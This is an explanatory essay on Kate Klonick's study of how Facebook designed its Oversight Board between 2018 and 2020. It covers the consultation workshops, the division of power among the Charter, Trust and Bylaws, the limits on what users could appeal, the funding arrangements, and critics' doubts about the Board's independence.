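# Kate Klonick's study of how Facebook created its Oversight Board

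## Why Facebook wanted an outside board, and how Klonick watched it being planned (2018 to June 2019)

The Oversight Board is a panel of people from outside Facebook who hear appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post, and who can overrule those decisions. Facebook announced the plan in November 2018, and the Board began hearing cases in October 2020. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, spent about eighteen months following the employees in charge of designing the Board. The Yale Law Journal published her study of their work, *The Facebook Oversight Board*, on 30 June 2020, before the Board had decided any cases. The study also raises the harder question of whether a private company can really bind itself to an outside judge.

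### Moderation before the Board

Content moderation is a platform's review of what its users post to decide what stays up and what comes down. Facebook, which had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by the end of 2019, uses both software and human reviewers. When someone uploads a photo or video, Klonick explains, software computes a numerical fingerprint of the image, called a hash, and compares it with a database of material the company already knows is illegal or banned. Once a post is up, other users can flag it. A flagged post stays up while it waits in a queue for a human moderator, who sees it without details that identify the user and checks it against the Community Standards, Facebook's published rules. If the moderator finds no violation, the person who posted it never learns that anyone complained.

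How much the software catches depends on the kind of content. Facebook found 98.6 percent of the violent and graphic material it acted on in the third quarter of 2019 before any user reported it. The figure was 80.2 percent for hate speech and only 16.1 percent for bullying and harassment.

Very few people wrote Facebook's content rules. Until late 2008 a few dozen moderators worked from a one-page list of things to delete ("Hitler and naked people") and otherwise went by gut feeling. Dave Willner, who joined that year, worked under Jud Hoffman to write the first public Community Standards and a secret 15,000-word enforcement manual. Both men had grown up with American ideas of free speech, and Klonick finds little evidence of input from the Global South, where most Facebook users now live. Facebook bases the Standards on what it calls its Values, weighing "voice" against authenticity, safety,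 privacy and dignity. The company did not publish its detailed internal rules until April 2018.

US law left all of this to Facebook. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private firms, so the company may delete speech that Congress could never ban. In the internet's early years, it was unclear whether a site that policed its users' posts would become liable for them, as a publisher is. Congress settled this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from civil suits over what their users post, though not from federal criminal law or from claims over intellectual property and communications privacy. The First Amendment also limits what American legislators can order a platform to do about speech. In contrast, a 2017 German law required platforms to remove "manifestly illegal" posts within 24 hours of a complaint or face heavy fines.

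Before 2018, users could do little when Facebook removed a post by mistake. The company heard appeals over suspended accounts and deleted pages, but not over single posts. Users got posts restored by knowing someone at the company, finding an advocacy group with a contact there, or getting into the newspapers. In September 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook deleted the picture and suspended Egeland. The newspaper Aftenposten then printed a protest to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, on its front page. Other papers took up the story, and Facebook restored the photograph.

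In an interview for The Markup's *Watching Over the Facebook Oversight Board* (2021), Klonick recalled that Facebook had removed the page of a daily show she hosted with the writer Ben Wittes, after Wittes used a QAnon hashtag to promote an episode. Both hosts had contacts at Facebook, and Wittes had more than 400,000 followers on Twitter. They got the page back within half an hour. She called this "an inexact and inequitable system of justice".

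Ordinary users had some recourse by then, because Facebook had begun hearing appeals over some kinds of removed posts in April 2018. In the second and third quarters of 2019, it removed 4.28 billion items, not counting fake accounts. Users appealed 40.9 million of those removals, and Facebook restored 10.1 million items, about a quarter of those appealed. That is a high rate of admitted error, and Facebook still decided all the appeals itself.

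### Where the idea came from

Facebook's troubles had grown since the 2016 US election. Foreign disinformation campaigns had used the site, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of 87 million users, and in Myanmar mobs had organised on Facebook's services against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Legislators in Washington, London and Brussels held hearings. Zuckerberg began inviting academics and advocates to dinner at his home to ask what the company could do better, and Klonick thinks these dinners introduced him to the wider debate about how platforms govern speech.

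On 30 January 2018 Noah Feldman, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, wrote a brief memo proposing a "Facebook Supreme Court". Many people had ideas for reforming Facebook, but Feldman was a close friend of Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, who passed his memo to Zuckerberg. According to Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law professor plays instrumental role in creation of Facebook's content oversight*, the company then took Feldman on as an adviser and had him write a white paper. Klonick reports, however, that Facebook was already working on the concept, and that Brent Harris, the consultant who came to lead the project, started there the same month Feldman wrote the memo.

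Pressure for something similar came from outside Facebook. Academics and civil-liberties organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation drafted the Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation. They wanted platforms to publish figures on removals, notify users whose posts they removed, and offer a "meaningful opportunity for timely appeal". In the longer term, they wrote, companies should consider "independent external review processes". The drafters started from what any platform owes its users, while Feldman was writing to Facebook and argued that a court would solve the company's problems as well as its users'. The free-speech group Article 19 proposed a council covering the whole industry, but Facebook chose to build a body for itself.

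Zuckerberg suggested the idea in April 2018, when he told a Vox interviewer to imagine a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", staffed by people who did not work for Facebook. He formally announced the plan on 15 November, writing that Facebook "should not make so many important decisions about free expression and safety" alone, so it would set up an independent body by the end of 2019 to hear users' appeals. He left open who would choose the members, how they would stay independent, and how they would pick a few cases from what might be millions.

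He gave Klonick another reason in an interview excerpted in Radiolab's *Facebook's Supreme Court* (2021). He said that he would not always be running the company, and that he wanted structures that would protect free expression after he had gone. Critics suspected that Facebook wanted to hold off regulators and to have somebody else to blame. Klonick told Radiolab that her own main doubt had been the second suspicion, that the Board would be a scapegoat.

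### How Klonick got in

The employees who designed the Board called themselves the Governance Team. About ten people worked on it directly, dozens more from other parts of the company contributed time, and Nick Clegg was the only executive between Harris and Zuckerberg. Klonick asked to follow the team, on the conditions that she would sign no nondisclosure agreement and could tape every interview. She then sat in on meetings at the headquarters in Menlo Park, California, interviewed team members there and in Berlin, and collected internal emails and documents. The Knight Foundation, the Charles Koch Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation funded her work. She took no money from Facebook and, according to The Logic's *Big Tech podcast Kate Klonick on Facebook's oversight board*, did not accept free hotel rooms either.

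Facebook let Klonick, a law professor, record its staff even though the company was under heavy suspicion. It told her this was because no other academic or reporter had asked. In a long footnote, Klonick grants that this may be partly true but says that other motives very likely existed. She guesses that Facebook was worried about the Board's legitimacy, and that her work could help "gain elite buy-in" by showing the company's openness on a project centered on openness. She says she tried to stay alert to this and to keep the research from depending on her access.

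Klonick's access let her see what a company would leave out of a press release. She could hear employees disagree, see an idea dropped and then revived, and learn which problems they found hard. She could observe very little about why Facebook wanted a Board, and she presents her views on that as speculation. The employees she spent most time with had the job of making the Board work and presumably believed in it, they knew she was recording them, and people above them took part in the decisions. Some of her basic facts about the team, such as its size and when its members joined, come from emails from a Facebook communications employee.

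Other scholars had begun to worry about such arrangements. Early in 2021 Mike Ananny, who studies the ethics of journalism at the University of Southern California, wrote about "access scholarship" for Nieman Lab. Without naming anyone, he described academics who saw the Board's first decisions early on condition that they kept quiet until a set date. Ananny accepted that such deals can produce honest work. But he reported the objection that even an upright scholar who takes part "lends legitimacy" to a system in which the company decides who gets to know things. This objection still applies when there is no nondisclosure agreement, because the bargain can be tacit and suit both sides.

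Klonick answered such questions a few months later. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Did the Facebook Oversight Board drop the ball on Trump?* (2021) reports her saying that she had raised her own funds, that Facebook had no control over the finished work, and that she knew the company probably hoped to gain legitimacy from it. She said she had been well aware of the "traps of access journalism". This answers the charge of bias well, but it is a weaker answer to the objection Ananny described, which is to the arrangement and applies even if the scholar is honest. Still, her case differs from the one that prompted his essay. She disclosed her terms in print, including her doubts about why Facebook had agreed to them, and she was free to publish what she heard. If she had stayed away on principle, outsiders would know much less about how the team worked.

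### The consultation

In January 2019 Clegg published a draft of the Charter, the Board's founding document, built around eleven open questions. Facebook then spent five months asking people what they thought of it. The main events were two-day workshops in Singapore, Delhi, Nairobi, Mexico City, New York and Berlin.

The first workshop, in Singapore on 20 and 21 February, started badly because Facebook had prepared no presentation for the roughly forty people it had invited. "I figured they would just tell us what they thought of the Board," one organiser told Klonick. The guests had expected Facebook to explain the Board, and could hardly comment on it without that explanation. The team rebuilt the programme overnight, and the new version became the standard for later workshops. Each workshop opened with an introduction to content moderation and to the Board. Participants sat at tables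 of nine, each with an iPad holding the Community Standards and two cases, and acted as a panel. They voted on whether a post should stay up, argued about it for a few hours, and voted again.

Facebook later published four of the sample cases along with its own rulings:

| The post | What Facebook had decided |
|---|---|
| A list of male academics accused of sexual misconduct, without proof | Left it up, because it drew attention to a social issue |
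| Discriminatory remarks about a group in India, from a page known for satire | Restored it as satire |
| A candidate's livestream disparaging a passerby's gender identity | Removed it to protect the passerby |
| An official's warning to a minority, comparing it to groups that had faced genocide | Removed it as hate speech |

The workshops' most memorable disagreement was over a joke by the comedian Marcia Belsky. She had posted a photograph of herself as a seven-year-old with a speech bubble reading "Kill all men", and Facebook had removed it as hate speech. Radiolab reports that participants in New York argued over whether it was funny and whether that mattered, then largely agreed that the picture should go back up. Participants in Berlin and Singapore leaned the same way, but in Nairobi, where people had come from across Africa, many saw incitement to violence.

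Berhan Taye, an Ethiopian who worked for the digital-rights group Access Now, was in the Nairobi room. She got the joke, and said that feminists like her might well have made it. But "humor is a luxury", she told Radiolab, for people who have lived through the real thing. She walked out at about four in the afternoon. Radiolab explains her reaction with an account of ethnic killings in Ethiopia. The worst of these came in October 2019, seven months after the workshop, but violence had already broken out in 2018, with gruesome pictures circulating on Facebook. Both rooms had the same post and the same rules. They disagreed about how dangerous the words were, which depends a good deal on where one reads them, and a single panel ruling for the whole world would have to choose between such readings.

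In all, 650 people from 88 countries attended the workshops and a series of smaller roundtables and town halls, and Facebook spoke to more than 250 others one to one. An online questionnaire, open from 1 April to 27 May in thirteen languages, drew 1,206 responses. The company published the results on 27 June 2019. People wanted the Board to be diverse and, above all, independent, but they could not agree on how to achieve this. Many disliked the idea of Facebook choosing the first members, but if a separate committee chose them, the company would still be "picking the pickers". Most thought the Charter should rest on a set of stated values, but disagreed about which ones.

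The clearest result was that 95 percent of respondents wanted the Board to be able to make policy recommendations, meaning advice on changing a rule rather than a ruling on one post. The figure means less than it appears to, because the 1,206 respondents had chosen to answer a questionnaire about a draft charter and can hardly represent billions of users. Facebook had also built the multiple-choice questions around that draft, which already gave the Board a part in developing policy, so respondents were mostly agreeing to something on offer. Clegg made clear in his foreword to the results that the Board would not hear complaints about how Facebook ranks posts in users' feeds.

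Opinion on the consultation was mixed. A joint statement by 27 civil-society groups and individuals welcomed it, but one critic quoted in Facebook's own report found it "not nearly iterative enough, nor transparent enough, to provide any legitimacy". Klonick calls it perhaps one of the largest recruitment and consultation efforts ever, but notes that Facebook disclosed little about how it found the people it met one to one or what difference their advice made.

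Facebook also used the workshops to look for Board members. An employee sat at each table and watched whether people listened, whether they had something useful to say about the problem, and how they treated someone hostile to their views. Facebook also wanted people who could change their minds, and the two rounds of voting showed who had done so after hearing the others. These are sensible criteria for choosing a judge, but they favour people willing to argue the case on the terms given. Taye, who had left because she thought the exercise missed the problem, would presumably not have scored well.

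## How the Charter, the Trust and the Bylaws divided power (mid-2019 to January 2020)

After the consultation, the Governance Team had to turn what it had heard into legal documents. Facebook published the Charter on 17 September 2019. In October it signed papers in Delaware that set up the Trust and a company to employ the Board, and it released the papers on 12 December. The Bylaws followed on 28 January 2020.

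The Charter is nine pages long, and some of the team called it a constitution. In *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court*, Klonick (2021) recalls a meeting where they used pens topped with feathers, like the American founders' quills. She noticed that someone had changed "users" to "people" throughout the draft, which seemed to extend the Board's authority to everyone in the world. Harris would tell her only that the feedback came from "very high in the company", and she later learned that Zuckerberg had been editing the draft to make it "more approachable". The final version, Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), defines "people" as those registered to use Facebook's services.

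As the Charter neared completion, the team took details out of it. Heather Moore, who led the work on the Board's structure, described this as "putting a stake in the ground", meaning that the Charter would set out the principles and leave the particulars to the Bylaws. Evelyn Douek, a Harvard graduate student who advised the team, saw a danger in leaving so much to the Bylaws. *Facebook's Oversight Board Bylaws* (Douek, 2020) opens with a congressman's old quip that whoever writes the procedure will always beat whoever writes the substance.

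### Choosing the members

Under the Charter, the Board has at least eleven members and probably forty, who serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three. Advisers who met the team in August 2019 disagreed about who the members should be. Journalists wanted mostly journalists, human-rights lawyers wanted human-rights lawyers, and the information scientists wanted "anyone but lawyers". The drafters named no profession and asked for people who had deliberated with an open mind as part of a team, could explain a decision under a set of rules, and knew something about online speech. Klonick reads this as a choice to build something closer to a court than to a parliament.

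Deciding who would choose the Board's members was harder. The problem with a committee appointed by Facebook, which the team called "selecting the selectors", had already come up during the consultation. Klonick thought a worldwide vote impractical and unlikely to end well. Facebook had asked users to vote on its policies in 2009, when 0.32 percent took part in the first referendum, and had quietly dropped the idea by 2012. One adviser suggested letting the first few members choose the rest. Lauren Rivera, who teaches at Northwestern University's business school, warned that groups that choose their own colleagues without guidance "just pick more people that look like them".

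The team settled on a mixed process in which Facebook would choose a few co-chairs, the co-chairs and Facebook would jointly fill the remaining seats, and the trustees would formally appoint everyone. Later, a committee of the Board would find new members, and Facebook could only suggest names, like any member of the public. Harris (2019), in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, presented this process as a response to people who had said that Facebook alone should not name the entire Board.

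Neither the Charter nor the Bylaws specified when the first stage would end. In October 2019 the team expected Facebook to withdraw once it had announced eleven to fifteen members. By March 2020 the team was planning a first group "in the twenties", and Fariba Yassaee, who ran the search, admitted to Klonick that Facebook's withdrawal at that point "might not happen".

Members can be removed for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case. Many on the team wanted the Charter to set out the removal procedure, but it went into the Bylaws instead. Two thirds of the Board must vote to remove a member, and the trustees must approve. Under another clause, the trustees "receive, verify, and act upon" requests for removal, and Klonick notes that this leaves it unclear who would investigate an accusation. The list of those who may make such requests includes Board members, the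 Board's director and the public, but not Facebook.

At a meeting in early June 2019, more than twenty employees discussed whether each panel hearing a case should include someone from the region concerned. Moore asked what "local" could mean when one American could hardly represent all of the United States. Others worried about finding the right person in time, or thought geography mattered no more than other cultural differences. The participants leaned against the idea, but by early August it was back as a central part of the Charter. Zoe Darmé, who ran the consultation, explained that the team had heard the request "over and over again".

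The drafters defined regions broadly to make the promise workable. The Bylaws divide the world into seven regions, including Sub-Saharan Africa, so a Senegalese member could fill the regional seat in a case about Ethiopia. That member also has only one of the panel's five votes. The rule makes it more likely that someone on the panel will know how a post would be understood where it appeared, but hardly guarantees this.

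### What users could appeal

In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread across Facebook, slowed to three-quarters speed so that she sounded drunk. YouTube removed the video, but Facebook refused to. The team designing the Oversight Board called a decision to leave content up a "keep-up" and a removal a "take-down". Whether users could appeal both kinds of decision became the most contentious question in the Board's design.

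Facebook's *Draft Charter* of January 2019 offered a Board that could reverse decisions to "allow or remove certain posts". Under the final Charter, either the person who posted the content or someone who had already reported it to Facebook can ask for a review. Someone who reported a post would usually have reason to complain only if Facebook had left it up. Klonick therefore reads the clause as a commitment to hear appeals about posts left up, and thinks the Board might one day use it as leverage.

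The Bylaws were much narrower. At launch, users could appeal only when Facebook had taken down a single item, such as a photo or a comment, that an ordinary user had posted on Facebook or Instagram. They could not appeal decisions to leave content up ("keep-ups"), decisions about advertisements, or the removal of a whole profile, page or group. The Bylaws also excluded anything on WhatsApp or Messenger and anything Facebook had removed to comply with the law. They listed keep-ups, groups and advertising as open to appeal "in the future", but gave no date.

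From the first day, Facebook itself could send the Board decisions to leave content up and questions about advertisements or groups. On the press call recorded in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), a German reporter asked whether the company would have referred something like the Pelosi video, which no user could have brought to the Board under these rules. Harris replied that Facebook would refer some of the hardest questions of the day, but that the Board needed a chance to "walk" first.

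Klonick reports that Douek told the team at one meeting, "This is the opposite of what was promised." Conspiracy theories, disinformation and hate speech reach the public mostly because platforms leave them up, and users who wanted Facebook to be stricter about them could not bring a case to the Board. Douek told Klonick that letting only Facebook refer such cases "stacks the deck" in its favour. She was milder in her article on the Bylaws, where she saw promising signs in them and called the Board's initial scope "fairly limited".

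Fay Johnson, the product manager who built the appeal system, gave the press several reasons for the delay in keep-up appeals. She said that Facebook's existing appeals worked mainly for removed posts, and that wrongful removals did great harm to free expression. An appeal against a keep-up also involves a second user, the one who wrote the post, who should be able to respond. Johnson thought it would help if the Board had published some decisions before these appeals began, so that people knew what to expect. Moore promised that keep-ups would be a "fast follow".

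The point about the second user is a good one and could justify a delay, but engineering was not Facebook's only concern. Clegg had told Klonick in 2019 that he was reluctant to let the Board take up sensitive topics early on, and that he would love "a relatively uncontroversial period of time". The limit on appeals helped to give him one. While it lasted, the Board could rule that Facebook had removed too much, but could rule that it had removed too little only when Facebook asked.

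### How far a ruling reached

Darmé called the extent of the Board's power the "most controversial issue by far". Many outsiders wanted to constrain Facebook, and some wanted the Board to write all of the company's content rules. When the team tested this in a simulation, nobody wrote a rule. People inside the company, by contrast, feared that a ruling might wreck the business, and Klonick sometimes heard employees ask one another, "What if they get rid of the newsfeed?"

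The team also had to decide how far one panel's decision should bind later panels. At the August meeting, some people argued that strict precedent would tie the Board to its early decisions, made when it knew least. Others replied that without it, two panels could give opposite answers to users with nearly identical posts, which would be unfair to whoever lost. Under the Charter's compromise, earlier decisions have "precedential value" and later panels should treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts or policies are substantially similar. A panel may depart from an earlier decision, but it should have a good reason.

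Facebook has a much weaker duty. It must carry out the Board's decision on the post in question, unless doing so would break the law. If it finds "identical content with parallel context" elsewhere, it only has to analyse whether it is "technically and operationally feasible" to treat that content the same way. Unlike an American Supreme Court ruling, a Board ruling does not become law for everybody in the same position.

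Limiting each Board decision to a single post has a practical justification. Software can find copies of a photograph, but one person may share a picture of an atrocity to condemn it and another to celebrate it, and restoring both because the Board had restored one would be a mistake. This is a reason to check each copy, but it does not explain why Facebook alone should do the checking or decide what counts as feasible. Klonick's articles suggest a simpler explanation, that the company was nervous about what it was giving away.

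If the Board wants to change a rule, it has to make a policy recommendation. Facebook must consider it and answer publicly, but may refuse. This is similar to what legal scholars call weak-form review, in which a court can tell the legislature that a law is wrong but the legislature has the last word. Such an arrangement works only as well as the public pressure behind it. Klonick thought that requiring Facebook to answer publicly might in time give the Board real influence. Darmé was less happy with the outcome, saying, "It's not what people told us they wanted."

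### The money, and who holds it

People consulted in 2019 had often suggested putting a separate trust between Facebook and the Board. The team agreed, then debated how to fund the trust. Facebook could contribute every year and review the Board's performance each time, but the trustees would have to keep asking for money from the company the Board was judging. Or Facebook could provide an endowment large enough to fund the Board permanently from investment income. That would end the dependence, but Facebook would risk indefinitely funding a board that turned out to be useless.

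Facebook chose a sum in between, irrevocably committing $130 million to cover two three-year terms. That comes to roughly $22 million a year, for a staff of thirty to forty and up to forty part-time members. Harris (2019) wrote in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* that Facebook intended to keep paying after that. On the January press call, Moore said that two or three years of accounts would let the company start discussing an endowment internally.

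This was only an intention. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the agreement that set up the Trust, does not require anyone to add money later, apart from an exception in the part on trustees' liability. The trustees also have to keep the money in a fund of US government securities unless Facebook lets them invest it elsewhere, so they could not try to grow it into an endowment on their own.

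The Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which holds property for a stated purpose rather than for particular people, as an ordinary trust does. Its purpose is to create and protect the Board. Delaware was convenient because it lets such a trust run indefinitely, as a charity can, and lets the founder divide the work among different trustees (Business Law Today, 2019).

Facebook funds the Trust, which owns a limited liability company, Oversight Board LLC, and pays its bills. The company signs contracts with the Board's members and employs its staff, so neither group works for Facebook. The trust company of Brown Brothers Harriman, a bank, looks after the money as corporate trustee. Between three and eleven individual trustees, each paid $200,000 a year, approve the Board's budget and formally appoint its members.

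Facebook appoints the trustees. The agreement has more than two pages on how a trustee may leave or lose the post, and gives the Board no role in the process. The individual trustees also manage the company, which makes at least one safeguard odd, because the managers need the individual trustees' consent to end a member's contract and the two groups are the same people. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* noted that Facebook had not yet named any individual trustees when the Bylaws came out.

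Facebook gave up its authority over the Trust "except with respect to key provisions" and in exceptional circumstances. For example, the trustees need Facebook's consent to form another company or move the money to a similar trust. The Charter calls the Board's rulings binding, but in the Trust Agreement Facebook says only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them.

How lasting any of these terms are depends on who can change them:

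| What someone wants to change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| The Charter | Facebook, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees |
| The Trust Agreement | Facebook, the individual trustees and the corporate trustee |
| The company agreement | The individual trustees and the corporate trustee |
| Bylaws on the Board's members, staff and transparency reports | Two thirds of the Board |
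| Bylaws on everything else, including what users may appeal | Facebook, in every case |
| The Community Standards and the Values | Facebook alone |

Harris had described the Bylaws differently. In September 2019 he wrote that "ultimately the board alone" would be able to change them, and in January he told reporters that it could do so without Facebook's input. Klonick reads the published text as giving the Board that power only over its internal affairs. On the rules about what users may appeal, she writes in one place that Facebook must approve any change, and in another that only Facebook can make one, after consulting the Board and the trustees. Either way, the Board could not widen its own jurisdiction. It also could not stop Facebook from rewriting the Community Standards, which the Charter requires the Board to apply.

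### One post under the January 2020 rules

Suppose a woman in Nairobi posts the "Kill all men" picture from the workshops, and Facebook removes it as hate speech. Under the rules of January 2020, some of which later changed, she first appeals within Facebook. If the company stands by its decision, it gives her a reference number to enter on the Board's own website, which brings over the file on her post. She can add why she thinks Facebook was wrong, what she meant by the picture, and why the case matters to other people. She has to appeal, and the Board has to decide, within ninety days of Facebook's final decision.

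A user who appeals has little chance of a hearing, since Facebook estimated that as many as 200,000 posts a day would become eligible. A committee of five members sets the criteria the Board's staff use to sort appeals, and it selects cases by majority vote. The Charter directs the Board towards cases that could guide later decisions, so a joke that people on different continents disagree about is more likely to be heard than a moderator's obvious mistake.

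If the committee takes her case, it goes to a panel of five. Four are chosen at random from the Board, and the fifth is chosen at random from members from the region the post mainly affects, here presumably Sub-Saharan Africa. She never learns who they are or appears before them. They read her statement, Facebook's history of the case and reasons for its decision, and anything they have requested from outside experts. All five must attend and vote. They try to agree, but three votes are enough. They then explain their decision in writing, and can attach a dissent or a policy recommendation, perhaps for a wider exception for jokes.

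The draft then goes to the whole Board. Under the Charter, a panel's decision would stand unless a majority of members asked for another review. The Bylaws instead require a majority to approve the decision, and if it does not, a new panel rehears the case.

If the Board approves a decision to restore the picture, Facebook has seven days to put it back up. On the press call, a Fortune reporter added the seven days to the ninety and asked whether a ruling would still matter by then. Moore answered that ninety days was a maximum, and Johnson said that translation and written statements take time. Only Facebook can require a faster ruling, which it can do in urgent cases with possible real-world consequences. The Board then has thirty days to decide.

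Facebook also has thirty days to reply publicly to the recommendation about jokes, and it may reject it. Other people's copies of the picture stay down unless Facebook decides that their context is parallel and that restoring them is feasible. If Facebook had left the picture up, a neighbour who wanted it gone could have reported it to Facebook but could not have appealed to the Board.

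## Klonick's verdict in 2020 and the first objections

When the study went to press, the Board had founding documents but had not heard a case, so Klonick could judge only its design. She asked whether that design would give users due process, meaning a fair procedure before someone in power rules against them. Drawing on the legal scholars Martin Redish and Lawrence Marshall, she wrote that due process needs transparency and an independent adjudicator.

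### Transparency and independence on paper

For Klonick, transparency means that people know five things: what the rule is, that they have allegedly broken it, that they can ask for a review, how the review works, and what the reviewer decided. She thought Facebook and the Board did well on most of these. Facebook had published its detailed rules and told users when it removed their posts, and the Board would explain its decisions in plain language on a website in eighteen languages. But outsiders could not check whether moderators applied the published rules. The members of each panel would also stay anonymous, and the Board would choose its cases in private.

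Klonick divided independence into three kinds. Jurisdictional independence covers the Board's authority over others and its power to govern itself. She found "significant and meaningful limits" here, mainly because Facebook controlled what users could appeal. As a way around this, she considered whether the trustees could use their power to form companies to create a legislature that represented users and wrote content rules. But they would need Facebook's consent, and it was unclear whether the Board could ask them to try.

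Intellectual independence means freedom from bias and outside control when deciding cases. Klonick called the Board's intellectual independence "robust" because the Board chose which user appeals to hear, Facebook could not remove members, and nobody who had worked for Facebook or was in litigation with it could join. But she also warned that Facebook's long involvement in choosing the first members posed "significant long-term risks" to that independence. Both judgments can be right if Facebook soon stopped choosing members, but the documents set no date for that.

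Facebook also helped train the members. In her 2021 article, Klonick reports that the company assigned them readings, some of which one member called "just P.R. crap", and that its employees sat in on early meetings and practice deliberations. The founding documents had not prevented this, but the employees stopped attending after members complained.

Klonick concluded that the Trust and its irrevocable $130 million gave the Board "meaningful financial independence". She compared this to the way secure tenure and salaries protect judges. Facebook could not punish the Board for a ruling by taking back the money. But a judge's salary lasts as long as the job. The grant would cover about six years, although a member could serve for nine, and Facebook was not obliged to give more.

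Gowder (2023), in *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, called the arrangement tentatively convincing "at least until the trust money runs out". A member who wants the Board to survive has little reason to worry about Facebook's reaction in the first year of a grant, but more reason by the fifth. Gowder also worried that members might shape their decisions with future jobs in mind, though he thought unsigned decisions could reduce that risk.

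Users gained a procedure but no accompanying rights. The Charter's introduction describes freedom of expression as a fundamental human right, but Klonick points out that none of the documents guarantees it. The Board would check whether Facebook followed its own principles, which Facebook could rewrite. The Charter does require the Board to pay attention to human-rights norms on free expression, which Klonick considered "better than nothing".

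### Why Facebook might keep its word

The founding documents took some decisions away from Facebook and left it others:

| | What Facebook gave up | What Facebook kept |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | The last word on any post the Board reviews | The decision whether to treat similar posts the same way |
| Rules | The option of ignoring recommendations in silence | The power to reject them and to rewrite the Community Standards |
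| Cases | The choice of which user appeals the Board hears | Control over what users may appeal |
| People | Any part in removing members | The appointment of trustees and a part in choosing the first members |
| Money | $130 million | The decision whether to pay more |

Klonick argues in several parts of the study that Facebook has an economic reason to honour its side of this bargain even when a ruling hurts the company. Facebook makes its money by showing advertisements to returning users, and whether they return depends on how much they trust the platform. She therefore calls the Board "an investment in building user trust". Because the Board publishes its decisions and Facebook has to answer its recommendations in public, people can see when the company resists, and their anger could cost it money.

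Facebook had given in to public pressure before. After it was slow to take down a murderer's video in April 2017, Zuckerberg promised to hire 3,000 more moderators. After the violence in Myanmar, the company changed its messaging software and hired more than a hundred moderators fluent in Burmese. Klonick describes this kind of accountability as "participatory and market-based", rather than based on votes or guaranteed rights. Her examples show that Facebook reacts to scandals, but they are weaker evidence that it would obey a ruling few people had heard of. She also admits that the same incentives might lead Facebook only to make the Board look meaningful.

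Gowder points out that pressure of this kind works only if disobeying the Board hurts the company more than obeying it, even when angry politicians threaten to punish the company for obeying. People have to find out that the company has disobeyed, and enough users or advertisers have to care enough to act together. Gowder doubted that they would, and he was no more confident that a court would enforce the company's promises.

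Klonick's footnotes contain another reason for doubt. She cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that leaving an internet platform is harder than people expect, and she grants that a platform can become so dominant that its users cannot really leave. If angry users stay, Facebook keeps most of its advertising income. Public pressure is also less useful against delay, because Facebook could put off widening the right to appeal for years without defying any ruling.

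Douek had raised a more basic objection, that the Board is no check on Facebook's power if everything it does serves the company's long-term interests. Gowder, who discloses that Facebook paid him to co-write a report on comparable institutions for its consultation, thinks this defines a check too narrowly. He argues that a company may do best in the long run by following fair rules and still be tempted to bend them for a powerful politician. An institution that helps it resist is a real check, much like a precaution a person takes against their own weakness of will. I find this persuasive in the example of the politician, but it assumes that Facebook's long-term interests match the public's. Critics who think its advertising business is itself the problem would reject that assumption.

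### What people inside the company said

Klonick's 2021 article includes remarks from inside Facebook that are not in her study. Members of the Governance Team sometimes called themselves "true believers", but some of their superiors were less keen. Elliot Schrage, then head of policy and communications, told people involved that he was sceptical of the project and did not think it could be improved. He later said through a spokesperson that he had supported better governance but had concerns about building a credible programme. Clegg had told Klonick in 2019 that he hoped for an uncontroversial start. A director of policy joked about how many decisions the company would "have to let the Oversight Board win to make it legit".

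The joke implies that the Board's victories were Facebook's to hand out, which fits Klonick's worry that the company might settle for the appearance of oversight. But it doesn't show that Facebook planned to do this, and the company could not rig the results of cases that users brought.

Klonick reports that Feldman presented his idea to Facebook's directors in November 2018. Some doubted that it would do enough for the company's legitimacy, and others feared rulings that would hurt the business. Zuckerberg defended it, saying that he spent a huge share of his time on individual high-profile posts and that experts might decide them better. Facebook's corporate structure lets him act alone, and he soon ordered the work to begin. The commitment therefore depended heavily on him, and he might change his mind. Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, seems to have understood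 this. Before joining the Board, she asked him to promise that Facebook would follow its decisions, and told Klonick, "I had to hear it from Mark Zuckerberg myself."

Harris compared the Board to Tinkerbell, the fairy in *Peter Pan* who lives only if people believe in her. He was discussing Facebook's debate over whether to send the Board its January 2021 suspension of Donald Trump. "You just have to have enough people that believe," he told Klonick. Her own theory is similar, since Facebook risks little by defying a Board that nobody takes seriously.

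### Public relations, regulation and blame

Most early critics objected to the Board, not to Klonick's study. In May 2019, the law blog Balkinization reported that many of them expected "window dressing". Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar, doubted that a body overseeing a single company and making non-binding recommendations would have much effect. In June 2020, the nonprofit Accountable Tech began running ads on Facebook with photographs of Board members, telling one of them by name to "speak up or step down". In May 2021, The Daily Beast's *Facebook’s Toothless, Authoritarian ‘Oversight Board’ Is Downright Trumpy* called the Board "first and foremost a public relations stunt".

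Zuckerberg denied this. He told Klonick that he was not seeking short-term relief for himself or Facebook, and that a structure people trusted could create legitimacy and real oversight over time. Whatever the company's motives, an appeal open to people without connections is an improvement. Klonick notes that Facebook had removed the napalm photograph thousands of times before a well-connected Norwegian writer posted it and the newspapers took an interest.

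Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Klonick that the Board was "a gigantic waste of time and money". She thought its famous members and generous budget would hold off regulation while Facebook handed its most controversial decisions to someone else. The Board also could not address some of the company's worst problems. In May 2020 a conspiracy video called "Plandemic", which claimed that vaccine companies had created Covid-19 for profit, drew 1.8 million views on Facebook in the few days before the company removed it. A ruling on one post, up to ninety days later, would not have stopped the video from spreading. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, wanted a "virality disruptor" to stop fast-spreading posts until someone had reviewed them. Zephyr Teachout of Fordham University wanted to end targeted advertising and break up the company.

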